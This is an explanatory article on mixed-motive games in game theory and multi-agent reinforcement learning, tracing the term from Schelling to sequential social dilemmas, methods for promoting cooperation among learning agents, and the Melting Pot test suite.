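# Mixed-motive games in multi-agent reinforcement learning and Cooperative AI research

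## What is a mixed-motive game, and how did the term reach machine learning?

A mixed-motive game is one in which the players' interests agree over some outcomes and conflict over others. In wage bargaining, for example, the union and the employer want different wages, but both would rather settle than go through a ruinous strike. The term comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a book about bargaining, threats and nuclear deterrence. It is now common in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several artificial agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each from its own reward. Social psychologists adopted the term before machine-learning researchers did, and the latter worked on such games for years under other names.

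### Payoffs

In game theory a game is any situation in which each participant's best choice depends on what the others do. The simplest kind has two players who each choose one action, once, at the same time. A payoff matrix sets out the results. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the cell where they meet holds two numbers, the row player's payoff first. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs that Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, gave it:

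| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The row player earns more by defecting whatever the column player does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the column player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the column player defects. The same is true for the column player, so if both maximize their own payoffs, each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's.

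Let $R_i(a)$ be player $i$'s payoff when the players take the joint action $a$. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a two-player zero-sum game as one in which $R_1(a) = -R_2(a)$ for every $a$, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. In a two-player common-payoff game, $R_1(a) = R_2(a)$ for every $a$. The Prisoner's Dilemma is neither zero-sum nor common-payoff.

### Schelling's test

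By the late 1950s game theorists had good results on zero-sum games and were applying the same methods to everything else. Schelling objected that strikes, price wars, threats of war and handling one's own children all involve conflict but also some need for accommodation, "even if only in the avoidance of mutual disaster". He wanted to treat the zero-sum game as "a limiting case rather than a point of departure". The opposite limit, in his account, was a game of pure collaboration, in which the players rank all the outcomes identically.

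He illustrated the range with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who sit on separate trains, out of touch, each having to decide whether to get off at the next station. Schelling described three ways of paying them and gave no figures, but small ones will do (Holmes's payoff first):

- Holmes wins a prize if they get off at different stations, and Moriarty wins it if they get off at the same one. The outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). This is pure conflict.
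- Both win if they get off at the same station, whichever it is. The outcomes are (1, 1) and (0, 0). This is pure common interest.
- Both win if they get off at the same station, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty at another. The outcomes are (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 0). This is the mixed case.

In all three, each man has to guess what the other will guess about him, but the cases differ in how the two men's preferences align. Schelling tested this alignment by plotting every outcome as a point, with one player's payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. If the line joining two points slopes up, both players prefer the same outcome, and if it slopes down, they prefer different ones. In a pure-conflict game all the points lie on a downward-sloping line, and in a pure common-interest game they all lie on an upward-sloping one. A game is mixed if the line slopes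 up for at least one pair of points and down for at least one other.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has four outcomes, which form six pairs. The line from (1, 1) to (3, 3) has a slope of +1 because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The other five lines slope down. The line between (0, 4) and (4, 0) has a slope of −1, and the four lines joining a lopsided outcome to an even one have slopes of −3 or −1/3. The game only just passes the test, because the players' preferences agree on only one pair.

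Holmes and Moriarty's third payoff is what game theorists call Bach or Stravinsky. Two people want to go to a concert together, and one prefers Bach while the other prefers Stravinsky:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Here the proportions are reversed. The lines from (0, 0) to (2, 1) and from (0, 0) to (1, 2) slope up, with slopes of 1/2 and 2, because both players would rather meet than not. Only the line between the two meetings slopes down, with a slope of −1, but the game still has lines of both kinds, so it is also mixed-motive.

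Bach or Stravinsky is a mixed-motive game but not a social dilemma. In a social dilemma, all players do better by cooperating, but greed or fear gives each a reason to defect. Bach or Stravinsky has no outcome that corresponds to cooperation. If cooperating meant giving way to the other player's taste, two cooperators would go to different halls and earn nothing, just as two defectors would. Calling "Bach" the cooperative choice doesn't work either, because it favors the player who prefers Bach. The players have to agree on which concert to attend, but once they have agreed, neither is tempted to exploit the other.

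Schelling's test also differs from a classification that looks only at the players' favourite outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning* describes such a scheme for two-player, two-action games, in which a game is "no-conflict" if both players like the same outcomes best. Leibo and colleagues give the Stag Hunt the outcomes (4, 4), (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Under that scheme it is a no-conflict game, because both players like (4, 4) best. Under Schelling's test it is mixed, because the line between (3, 0) and (0, 3) slopes down, and the game is hard because players risk ending up with the 0.

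A footnote in Schelling's book tightens the test in two ways, the first of which accounts for chance. Without (1, 1), the line between any two remaining points in the Prisoner's Dilemma slopes down, which looks like pure conflict. But if the players could toss a coin between (0, 4) and (4, 0), each would expect 2, and both would rather have (3, 3) for certain. They therefore share an interest even though they rank the three outcomes in exactly opposite order. For strictly pure conflict, the points must lie on a *straight* falling line, on axes that measure utility (payoffs scaled so that they also capture each player's attitude to gambles).

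The second refinement is that threats and bribes can turn a game of pure common interest into a mixed one. If one partner can threaten to wreck the result unless the other pays, the payment is itself a possible outcome, and the players' interests conflict over it. Classifying a game as pure or mixed therefore requires counting everything the players can do to each other, which is easy for a game written as a matrix and much harder for a simulated world.

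### The name, and what psychologists did with it

Schelling settled on "bargaining game or mixed-motive game" after trying other labels, including the unwieldy "variable-sum–variable-proportions" and the dull "imperfect-correlation game". He noticed that English has "partners" for people with common interests and "opponents" for people in conflict, but no good word for two people who are both. He added that, for each player, "mixed-motive" meant "the ambivalence of his relation to the other player", not that he was unclear about his own preferences. Schelling used "nonzero-sum" more broadly, for both mixed-motive games and games of pure common interest.

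The idea was less obvious than it now looks. In his preface to the 1980 edition, Schelling recalled a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had become a British defence minister. Strachey had always known that conflict and common interest could exist side by side, but until he read the book he had thought they were separable rather than parts of one structure. *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to Schelling's Nobel prize, describes his contribution similarly. John Nash had proved that every game with finitely many strategies has an equilibrium, and Schelling worked out the equilibria of particular mixed games and considered what they implied about real conflicts.

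The definition firmly dates from 1960, but the term may be slightly older than the book. Schelling had already made the case in a 1958 article, *The strategy of conflict. Prospectus for a reorientation of game theory*. The article's opening paragraph, reproduced in the blog post *Schelling, Brexit and Trump* (2017), is nearly identical to the one that opens the book's fourth chapter. It already describes conflict as "mixed with mutual dependence", but calls the games "non-zero-sum". The term "mixed-motive" could still appear in the article's remaining sixty or so pages.

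Psychologists were using the term within five years. *Cooperative and competitive behavior in mixed-motive games* (Gallo and McClintock, 1965) appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, which had also published Schelling's article. In psychology the term came to cover bargaining and social dilemmas, and its meaning shifted a little. Psychologists tended to describe a person with two motives, one to compete and one to cooperate, where Schelling had described a relation between two people. The difference is harmless for most purposes, but it matters for artificial agents, which usually have only one motive each, their reward. A game between them is mixed-motive in Schelling's sense because of how their rewards are related, and no agent needs to have conflicting motives.

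### Agents that learn

A matrix game ends after each player makes one choice. The standard model for agents that act over time is the Markov game. At any moment the game is in some state, such as the position of every agent and object on a grid. Each agent observes all or part of the state and picks an action. The joint actions, sometimes with an element of chance, determine the next state and each agent's reward, and then the agents observe and act again.

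An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. Formally, a policy assigns to each observation a probability for each available action. Agent $i$'s long-term payoff from a set of policies is

$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2\, r_{i,2} + \cdots \right],$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is its reward at step $t$, given the state and everyone's actions, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Leibo and colleagues used 0.99 by default, at which a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of an immediate one. A matrix game is the special case with a single state that everybody can see.

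In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trying actions, observing the rewards, and shifting towards the actions that led to higher rewards. When several agents learn at once, each one's environment includes the others, whose behaviour keeps changing as they learn, so a policy that did well early in training may do badly later. Since $V_i$ depends on every agent's policy, one can build a payoff matrix with policies in place of actions and long-term payoffs as the entries, then ask Schelling's question about it.

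### From "general-sum" to "mixed-motive"

For a long time few people in the field used his term. They usually said "general-sum", for games whose payoffs need not add up to a constant. Michael Littman's 1994 paper on Markov games, a founding text of multi-agent reinforcement learning, dealt with the two-player zero-sum case. Junling Hu and Michael Wellman went beyond that case in 1998, and Littman used "general-sum games" in a title in 2001. Looking back on this work, Leibo and colleagues called the general-sum case "significantly more challenging" because the algorithms needed strong assumptions, had to track several possible equilibria, or had to model the other players. Researchers also studied individual mixed-motive games. By 1996, Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites had studied learning agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

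"General-sum" is a broader term than "mixed-motive". It places no restriction on the players' interests, so even a game in which they agree completely can be general-sum. The term is useful for developing algorithms that work for any payoffs, but less useful for studying when agents will cooperate.

In 2017, Leibo and colleagues, then at DeepMind, introduced sequential social dilemmas, which are Markov games whose cooperative and defecting policies yield the payoffs of a social dilemma. They classed these as general-sum Markov games, but also wrote of a "mixed incentive structure" and a "mixed motivation structure", which express Schelling's idea in close to his own wording. They did not cite his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. For the tension between individual and collective rationality, they cited the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. They cited Schelling only once, near the end, for his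 1978 book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* and its example of how people choose seats in a lecture hall.

A companion paper, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017), used Schelling's diagrams to extend the analysis beyond two players. These diagrams plot what a player earns from each of two choices against the number of other players who make one of those choices.

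"Social dilemma" remained the phrase used in paper titles. Examples include Lerer and Peysakhovich's *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues' *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), and Eccles, Hughes and colleagues' *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019). Titles are weak evidence of which terms researchers used, though, and "mixed-motive" may well have appeared in the text of papers from these years.

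*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) divides interactions into "pure-motive" ones, such as the card game Hanabi and the board game Go, and mixed-motive ones, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. It cites Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* for this division and quotes his explanation of the term in a footnote. Its abstract names "the imperfect correlation of incentives between group members" as the defining characteristic of mixed-motive games, wording that returns to the label Schelling had found too dull.

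They also applied the term to earlier research, including the 2017 paper by Leibo and colleagues and Lerer and Peysakhovich's work. They were probably not the first to use it in deep reinforcement learning, since they refer to existing "studies of reinforcement learning in mixed-motive games" as if readers would know what those were. But they clearly connected research on social dilemmas to the book that had defined the wider category. Two of them, Leibo and Edward Hughes, had helped to write much of that research.

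Machine learning research on mixed-motive games also drew on psychology. McKee and colleagues took their model of social preferences from social psychologists, and *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) cites a psychology review, *Interpersonal relations: Mixed-motive interaction*.

Since 2020, some writers have used the term more broadly than others. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) places games with "mixed motives" in the "broad middle" between pure common interest and pure conflict, as Schelling did. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) begins its section "Cooperation with Mixed Motivation" with social dilemmas and calls them central to the subject. This fairly reflects what researchers had been working on, but a reader could easily conclude that "mixed-motive game" and "social dilemma" mean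 the same thing, and so overlook games like Bach or Stravinsky, which is mixed-motive but not a social dilemma.

*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of test environments for learning agents, defines mixed-motive settings as those in which agents have "partially overlapping and partially opposing objectives". It treats the relative weight of cooperation and competition as a continuous parameter and examines how the ranking of learning algorithms depends on it. Schelling's slope test cannot provide such a parameter because it only sorts games into classes. It puts the Prisoner's Dilemma and Bach or Stravinsky in the same class, although five of the six pairs of outcomes slope down in the Prisoner's Dilemma and only one of the three does in Bach or Stravinsky.

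## How do sequential social dilemmas turn cooperation into something agents must learn?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player cooperates by choosing a row of the payoff matrix. In a simulated grid world, an agent can step, turn, stand still or fire a beam, and whether it has cooperated depends on the combined effect of hundreds of these actions. Leibo and colleagues therefore used "cooperate" and "defect" to describe whole policies. Their agents had to learn whether to cooperate or defect and, at the same time, how to carry out that choice.

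### The definition

It starts from an ordinary two-player matrix game with four payoffs. $R$ is what each player gets if both cooperate, and $P$ what each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ (for temptation) and the cooperator gets $S$ (for sucker). The game is a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

1. $R > P$: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. $R > S$: mutual cooperation beats being the sucker.
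3. $2R > T + S$: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. $T > R$ (greed) or $P > S$ (fear), or both.

The third condition makes the same comparison as Schelling's coin toss. The fourth condition separates three classic games, here with the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues gave them:

| | $R$ | $P$ | $S$ | $T$ | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | greed and fear |
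| **Chicken** | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | greed |
| **Stag Hunt** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | fear |

To apply this to a Markov game, the researcher picks a measurable behaviour, such as how often an agent fires at the other. Policies that score below one threshold count as cooperating, and policies that score above a second, higher threshold count as defecting. The researcher then plays cooperators against cooperators, cooperators against defectors and defectors against defectors, and averages what each side earns to estimate $R$, $P$, $S$ and $T$. If these estimates satisfy the four conditions for at least some starting states, the Markov game is a sequential social dilemma.

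### Two games with the same matrix

In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each. Either can fire a beam, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a set time. Hitting the other agent earns no reward, so the only reason to do it is to collect apples without competition. Each agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-term reward of each available action. It treated the other agent as part of the environment.

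After 40 million training steps, agents fired at each other often if apples grew back slowly or if a hit removed the rival for a long time. They mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful and removals were short. In most of the settings that qualified as a social dilemma, the estimated payoff matrix was a Prisoner's Dilemma, where both greed and fear give players a reason to defect. Greed here is the temptation to remove a peaceful rival and collect apples alone. Fear arises because a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never has the apples to itself, whereas two aggressive players keep knocking each other out, which gives each some time alone with them.

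In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt one prey. When a wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius earns a reward, which is larger if both are there. The agents hunted together more often when the group bonus or the radius was larger. Some met up first and then hunted, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. Depending on the settings, the estimated payoff matrix was a Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt.

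Leibo and colleagues then trained agents with networks of two sizes. The larger networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. This is because defecting is the harder skill in Gathering, where an agent has to aim to hit a moving rival but can pick apples while mostly ignoring the others. In Wolfpack, cooperating is harder than hunting alone because the wolves have to coordinate.

A payoff matrix can't show this difference because it lists the payoffs to players who already have their policies, not how hard each policy was to learn. Both games can produce a Prisoner's Dilemma, so an analyst who saw only the matrices would predict the same behaviour in both. This is the paper's best argument for studying the longer games, although it rests on two games and small networks of two sizes.

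In both games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more. This is surprising because in the standard theory of repeated games, patience usually helps cooperation, since players can punish defection later. In Gathering, however, removing a rival increases an agent's reward only after a delay, so an agent must be patient to learn to do it.

*Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's popular account of the work, likens the trained agents to the perfectly rational actor of economics. The paper's claims are more cautious. Its agents do not reason about each other's learning, and Leibo and colleagues suggest that the agents model only the part of cooperation that comes from habit.

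### Who draws the line?

The definition is weak because the researcher chooses both the behaviour and the thresholds, and a different choice could give a different matrix. Leibo and colleagues replied that cooperativeness in sequential behaviour is "usually a graded property", so anyone who wants two categories has to divide a continuum somewhere. Their reply is a fair defence of having thresholds, but it doesn't help researchers decide where to put them.

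"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" sorted policies by the environments in which the agents had trained. In Gathering, the cooperators came from environments with plentiful apples and short removals from the game, and the defectors from environments with scarce apples and long removals. This separates the two groups clearly but describes only the extremes.

The choice of behaviour used to define defection matters more than the cut-off. For example, firing the beam counts as defection in Gathering, but in a closely related game it kept the apples from running out.

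### More than two players

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, by Perolat and colleagues, introduced that game. Twelve agents pick apples, which grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. Once agents pick every apple in an area, none grow back there until the next episode. A hit from the beam removes an agent from the game for 25 steps.

An agent alone in this world learned to harvest sustainably. Twelve agents together did well for about 900 episodes, while they were still clumsy, but then became so efficient that they wiped out the apples. At the low point they collected less than half as much as when they acted at random. The harvest recovered after about 1,500 episodes because the agents had learned to shoot each other with a beam, and fewer of them were picking at any one time. When the researchers disabled the beam, harvesting was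 much less sustainable. *Gossip Agents* (2026) concludes that sustainability in this game comes from excluding competitors rather than from voluntary restraint.

Perolat and colleagues took their Schelling diagrams from a 1973 article by Schelling. Hughes and colleagues, who cite Perolat and colleagues, used such diagrams a year later in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. In the earlier paper's diagram for late in training, agents who used the beam earned more than those who didn't, however many others used it. Everyone would therefore use it in equilibrium, although the group earned most when seven agents did not.

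Hughes and colleagues used the diagram to define sequential social dilemmas. Let $R_c(\ell)$ and $R_d(\ell)$ be the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors when $\ell$ players cooperate. The diagram plots $R_c(\ell+1)$ and $R_d(\ell)$ against $\ell$. These are the payoffs one player gets from cooperating and from defecting when $\ell$ of the others cooperate.

Suppose that five players can each make a contribution that costs the giver 3 and pays every player 1, the giver included. If $k$ others contribute, a player who also contributes earns $k + 1 - 3 = k - 2$, and one who doesn't earns $k$:

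| Others contributing ($k$) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Defect** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The defection curve lies 2 above the cooperation curve everywhere, yet each of the five players earns 2 if everyone cooperates and 0 if nobody does. A lone cooperator earns −2, which is also worse than mutual cooperation. Defecting earns more than cooperating both at the left end of the diagram, where no one else cooperates (fear), and at the right end, where everyone else does (greed). The game is therefore a social dilemma with both fear and greed.

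The printed inequalities are imprecise about which players they count, so it is safer to read these conditions off the curves. One inequality uses $R_c(0)$, which is literally the average payoff of cooperators when there are none, but must mean the payoff of a lone cooperator. Others compare $R_d(i)$ with $R_c(i)$. Taken literally, this compares defectors and cooperators within the same group, which isn't the choice any player faces.

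The slip can change whether a game counts as a dilemma. If players gave up only 0.5 to contribute, each would gain by contributing, since they would get 1 back. But in any group with both contributors and non-contributors, the non-contributors would still be 0.5 ahead, so the game would satisfy the inequality as written even though it is not a dilemma. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a test for language models, repeats the notation. The many-player definition also has no counterpart to $2R > T + S$, so it includes games in which players would do better by taking turns defecting than by always cooperating.

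### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues introduced two five-player games that researchers still use. In both, each apple gives a reward of 1, and a player can fine another player, which lowers its own reward by 1 and the other player's by 50.

- **Cleanup** is a public goods problem. Apples grow in an orchard only if a separate river is clean enough, and waste keeps building up in the river. Cleaning earns nothing and takes an agent away from the orchard. Each episode starts with the river too dirty for any apples to grow, so somebody has to clean before anybody can eat.
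- **Harvest** is a commons problem, with nearly the same rules as the twelve-player game. At each step an empty spot regrows its apple with a probability of 5% if at least three apples remain close by, 2% with two, 0.5% with one, and zero with none.

To draw the diagrams, the researchers needed agents that reliably cooperated or defected, so they altered the games to produce them. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small reward for the group's success. Both games passed the test, but the test still depended on the researchers' judgement, which they now used to choose the alterations instead of the threshold.

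### Two early remedies

Agents that learned from their own reward alone failed in both games. Hughes and colleagues borrowed a remedy from economics, inequity aversion, which changes what an agent tries to maximize:

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

The $\alpha$ term penalizes an agent for earning less than others, and the $\beta$ term for earning more. The researchers loosely call these envy and guilt. Because rewards in a Markov game arrive at different times, they compared running totals that give older rewards less weight.

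In the five-player example, if the other four contribute, a defector earns 4 and each of them earns 1, so guilt lowers the defector's utility to $4 - 3\beta$. Contributing gives 2, which is better once $\beta$ exceeds 2/3. If only one other player contributes, $\beta$ would have to exceed 8/3, even without envy. Guilt therefore promotes cooperation best when most of the others are already cooperating.

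The experiments fit this. In Cleanup, groups did well when all five agents had the guilt term, with two of them doing most of the cleaning. But the method needed a large share of such agents, and agents without the term could exploit them. In Harvest, a single agent with the envy term was enough because it fined those who took too much, although the fines used up much of what the group gained.

McKee and colleagues asked whether it helps if agents differ. They gave each agent a target for how rewards should be split, expressed as an angle. At 0° the agent is selfish, at 45° it wants others to earn as much as it does, and at 90° it wants the rewards to go to others. They trained populations of 30 and drew five agents for each episode. These are the average group returns, where "mixed" populations had varied angles averaging 75°:

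| | Selfish (0°) | All altruistic (90°) | Mixed (average 75°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cleanup** | −10 | 564 | 1,939 |
| **HarvestPatch** | 588 | 1,553 | 1,168 |

In Cleanup, the mixed populations earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists. In HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples, the altruists earned more. But in both games the altruists' rewards went to a few agents, while the mixed populations divided their rewards far more evenly.

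The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because McKee and colleagues trained no uniform population at 75°. The mixed groups therefore differ from the altruists in average angle as well as diversity. At 45°, where there were both mixed and uniform populations, diversity made little difference in Cleanup (6 against 1) and a modest one in HarvestPatch (764 against 666).

### What current methods achieve

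Agents that learn only from their own reward still fail to cooperate. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) found that agents trained this way with PPO, a standard modern algorithm, rarely cleaned in Cleanup. Methods that work change the agents' incentives, and recent research is largely about changing them with less tuning and information.

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong et al., 2026) has each agent train a second network to predict which action by another player would hurt the agent most. The agent fines actions that match the prediction, more heavily the closer the match, and fines less often if the other player doesn't improve. In the five-player example, contributing lowers a player's payoff by 2 on balance, so contributing becomes worthwhile if each of the other four would fine the player more than 0.5 for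 not doing so.

The method did best, or close to it, in four sequential dilemmas. In one of them, a two-player coin-collecting game, the group's total reward was 24.6, against 0.01 when the prediction network was untrained. A constant fine rate gave the same 24.6. Adapting the rate helped only against opponents that ignored the fines, where the punisher gave up less reward. The results look better than they otherwise would because the totals leave out both the fines and the reward given up to impose them, and because agents punish by a built-in rule, so none can leave punishing to others.

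Tang and colleagues also set the size of the fine by hand for each game. A fine that deters agents now may be too small if the rewards double. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) address this with DRIVE, in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*. An agent that has just done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own recent average and that reward, and both adjust their rewards accordingly.

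In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DRIVE effectively swaps $T$ and $S$, so a defector who exploits a cooperator ends up with 0 and the cooperator gets 4. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, even if all payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number. In tests that included a twelve-agent Harvest, DRIVE kept agents cooperating as rewards grew, shrank or jumped, though cooperation dipped briefly when rewards came close to zero. Rival methods with fixed incentives mostly deteriorated. But DRIVE depends on honest reports, and a false reply can penalize an agent that has done nothing wrong.

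DRIVE, inequity aversion and McKee and colleagues' angles all require agents to know what others earn. Mohamed and colleagues removed this requirement by having each agent learn a model of its own reward, then apply it to what it sees others do to estimate what it would have earned in their place. In Cleanup, this worked about as well as giving agents access to each other's true rewards.

The most productive group in Cleanup, which had access to the true rewards, collected 1,530 apples, but its poorest member got none and two of the five agents did 96% of the cleaning. A group that combined estimated rewards with inequity aversion shared both apples and cleaning almost equally and collected about 12% fewer apples. This method collapsed when agents could see only part of the map rather than all of it.

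Language models start these games with a great deal of knowledge about social dilemmas, but they still fail to sustain cooperation. Guo and colleagues tested eight recent models on versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules, in teams of five copies that kept notes from one trial to the next. Every team exhausted the orchard in Harvest. In Cleanup, nearly every team left the cleaning to fewer agents as the trials went on, and some agents wrote in their notes that they could rely on others to do it.

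Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the eight models, at first let apples grow back in Harvest. From the third trial on, almost all its copies concluded that restraint was pointless because the others would take the apples anyway. When it played Cleanup with four different models, it kept cleaning, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

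## What does Melting Pot test, and how have agents done in mixed-motive tests since?

Agents that train together adapt to one another. Suppose seven agents in Cleanup settle into a routine in which the same two always clean the river. All seven may score well, but their scores don't show what any of them would do in a group without a cleaner, or alongside three newcomers that only eat apples. Researchers call this kind of training self-play, and they had also evaluated many of their agents alongside the partners they trained with.

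Melting Pot, a test suite that DeepMind released in 2021, puts agents among strangers instead. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, sum up its design in an equation:

**substrate + background population = scenario**

The substrate is the game world, with its map, objects and rules. Formally, it is a Markov game in which each player sees only part of the state. The focal population is the agents under test, and the background population is a set of pre-trained agents, or "bots". Focal agents can train in the substrate for as long as their designers like, but they never play with the bots before the test, and their networks don't change during it.

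This makes new tests easy to create. Building a new environment for a single agent takes about as much work as designing a computer game, but with several agents, changing the co-players changes the task. The designers train a bot by rewarding it for particular events. If one reward can't produce the behaviour they want, they train several behaviours and link them with a short program. One bot made this way cleans the river only when others are cleaning.

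A scenario's score is the mean return of the focal players:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{focal}} \mathbb{E}[R_i],$$

where $m$ is the number of focal players and $R_i$ is the total reward of player $i$ over an episode. The bots' rewards don't count.

Scenarios vary in their mix of focal agents and bots. Focal agents are the majority in resident mode and the minority in visitor mode, and some scenarios split the places evenly. In universalization mode, copies of a single focal policy fill every place, which tests what would happen if everyone behaved that way. Leibo and colleagues compare the designers to a company making self-driving cars, which can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic.

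### One scenario, from training to score

Clean Up, Melting Pot's version of Cleanup, has seven players. In one resident scenario, four focal agents share the world with three bots that eat apples and never clean.

The best agents in this scenario used a "prosocial" version of V-MPO, a general-purpose learning algorithm, in which each agent learns to maximize the group's average reward. Seven of them trained together for a billion steps each, and by the end they averaged 188.6 apples each per episode.

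The test fills each of the four focal places with an agent drawn at random from the seven, and the same agent can fill more than one place. This penalizes a fixed division of labour. If exactly two of the seven had learned to clean, there would be a $(5/7)^4$, or about 26%, chance of drawing neither, which would leave the river dirty. The focal agents collected an average of 28.4 apples in the test, about 15% of what they had collected in self-play. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because the other three of the game's seven players eat apples without helping to clean.

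The other agents did worse:

| Average apples per focal agent | Self-play | With three free riders |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish agents (all three algorithms)** | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Prosocial A3C** | 36.9 | 3.5 |
| **Prosocial OPRE** | 72.8 | 18.7 |
| **Prosocial V-MPO** | 188.6 | 28.4 |

To compare scenarios, the researchers rescale each scenario's results so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. They meant the top score to come from an "exploiter", an agent trained directly on the test scenario. But the exploiter is selfish too, and in this scenario it also collected nothing. Prosocial V-MPO therefore sets the top of the scale with 28.4 apples and gets a 1.

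### What training for group reward taught

The full 2021 experiment covered 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues tested three algorithms, A3C, V-MPO and OPRE, which was designed for multi-agent games. They trained a selfish and a prosocial version of each, except in zero-sum games, where the group's reward is always zero. Every agent trained for a billion steps.

Prosocial agents did worse overall, but they were the only agents that did clearly better than random play in Clean Up. An agent that shares rewards has a reason to clean, because it benefits from every apple that anyone eats. Leibo and colleagues explain that prosocial agents did poorly elsewhere because they learn only to cooperate during training, so defectors can exploit them in the tests.

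The detailed scores suggest that this is only part of the explanation. In the suite's Prisoner's Dilemma, eight players walk around collecting "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, then hit one another with a beam to play a round. The mix of tokens that a player holds determines its move. A player with three "cooperate" tokens and one "defect" token, facing a player with only "cooperate" tokens, earns 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 3.25, and the other player earns 2.25. The one who earns less then leaves the game for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. These are the scores for A3C:

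| Scenario | Selfish | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 7.1 | 20.0 |
| **Six focal agents, two defecting bots** | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| **One focal agent, seven bots that always cooperate** | 30.9 | 5.7 |
| **One focal agent, seven bots that retaliate after two defections** | 52.3 | 8.7 |

The second row fits exploitation, but the third doesn't, because there the prosocial agent met only cooperators and still earned less than a third of what such agents had earned among themselves. In Stag Hunt, prosocial OPRE likewise earned 41.6 in self-play but only 16.4 among bots that mostly hunted stag. Leibo and colleagues also give Bach or Stravinsky as an example of exploitation by defectors, although that game has no defectors.

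The rules for ties may partly explain why agents that were good at creating joint benefits were bad at getting their own share of them, though this is a guess. When two players earn the same, the one hit by the beam leaves the game. The group's average reward is the same whichever player leaves, so training on the group's reward doesn't teach an agent to avoid being the one who does. In a test that counts only the agent's own reward, leaving lowers its score.

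In the last row, the selfish agents earned six times as much as the prosocial ones, even though the test's designers expected the best strategy against these bots to be cooperating until near the end. The selfish agents' low self-play score suggests that they mostly defected.

All these figures come from a single training run for each kind of agent on each substrate.

### A larger suite and a different ranking

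In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. They also added roles, so players in the same game can see different things and have different actions available. This time they trained each kind of agent three times per substrate.

A3C, renamed ACB, moved from last to first in the ranking of the three algorithms. The researchers attribute this mainly to their adding PopArt, a component that adjusts for rewards of very different sizes, which V-MPO already had in 2021. If so, the original ranking partly reflected a technical detail that has little to do with social ability.

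Prosocial agents again did worse on average, but they now did best in versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, in Clean Up, and in two of the harvesting games. The 2021 result therefore doesn't support a general rule that training for group reward makes agents worse with strangers.

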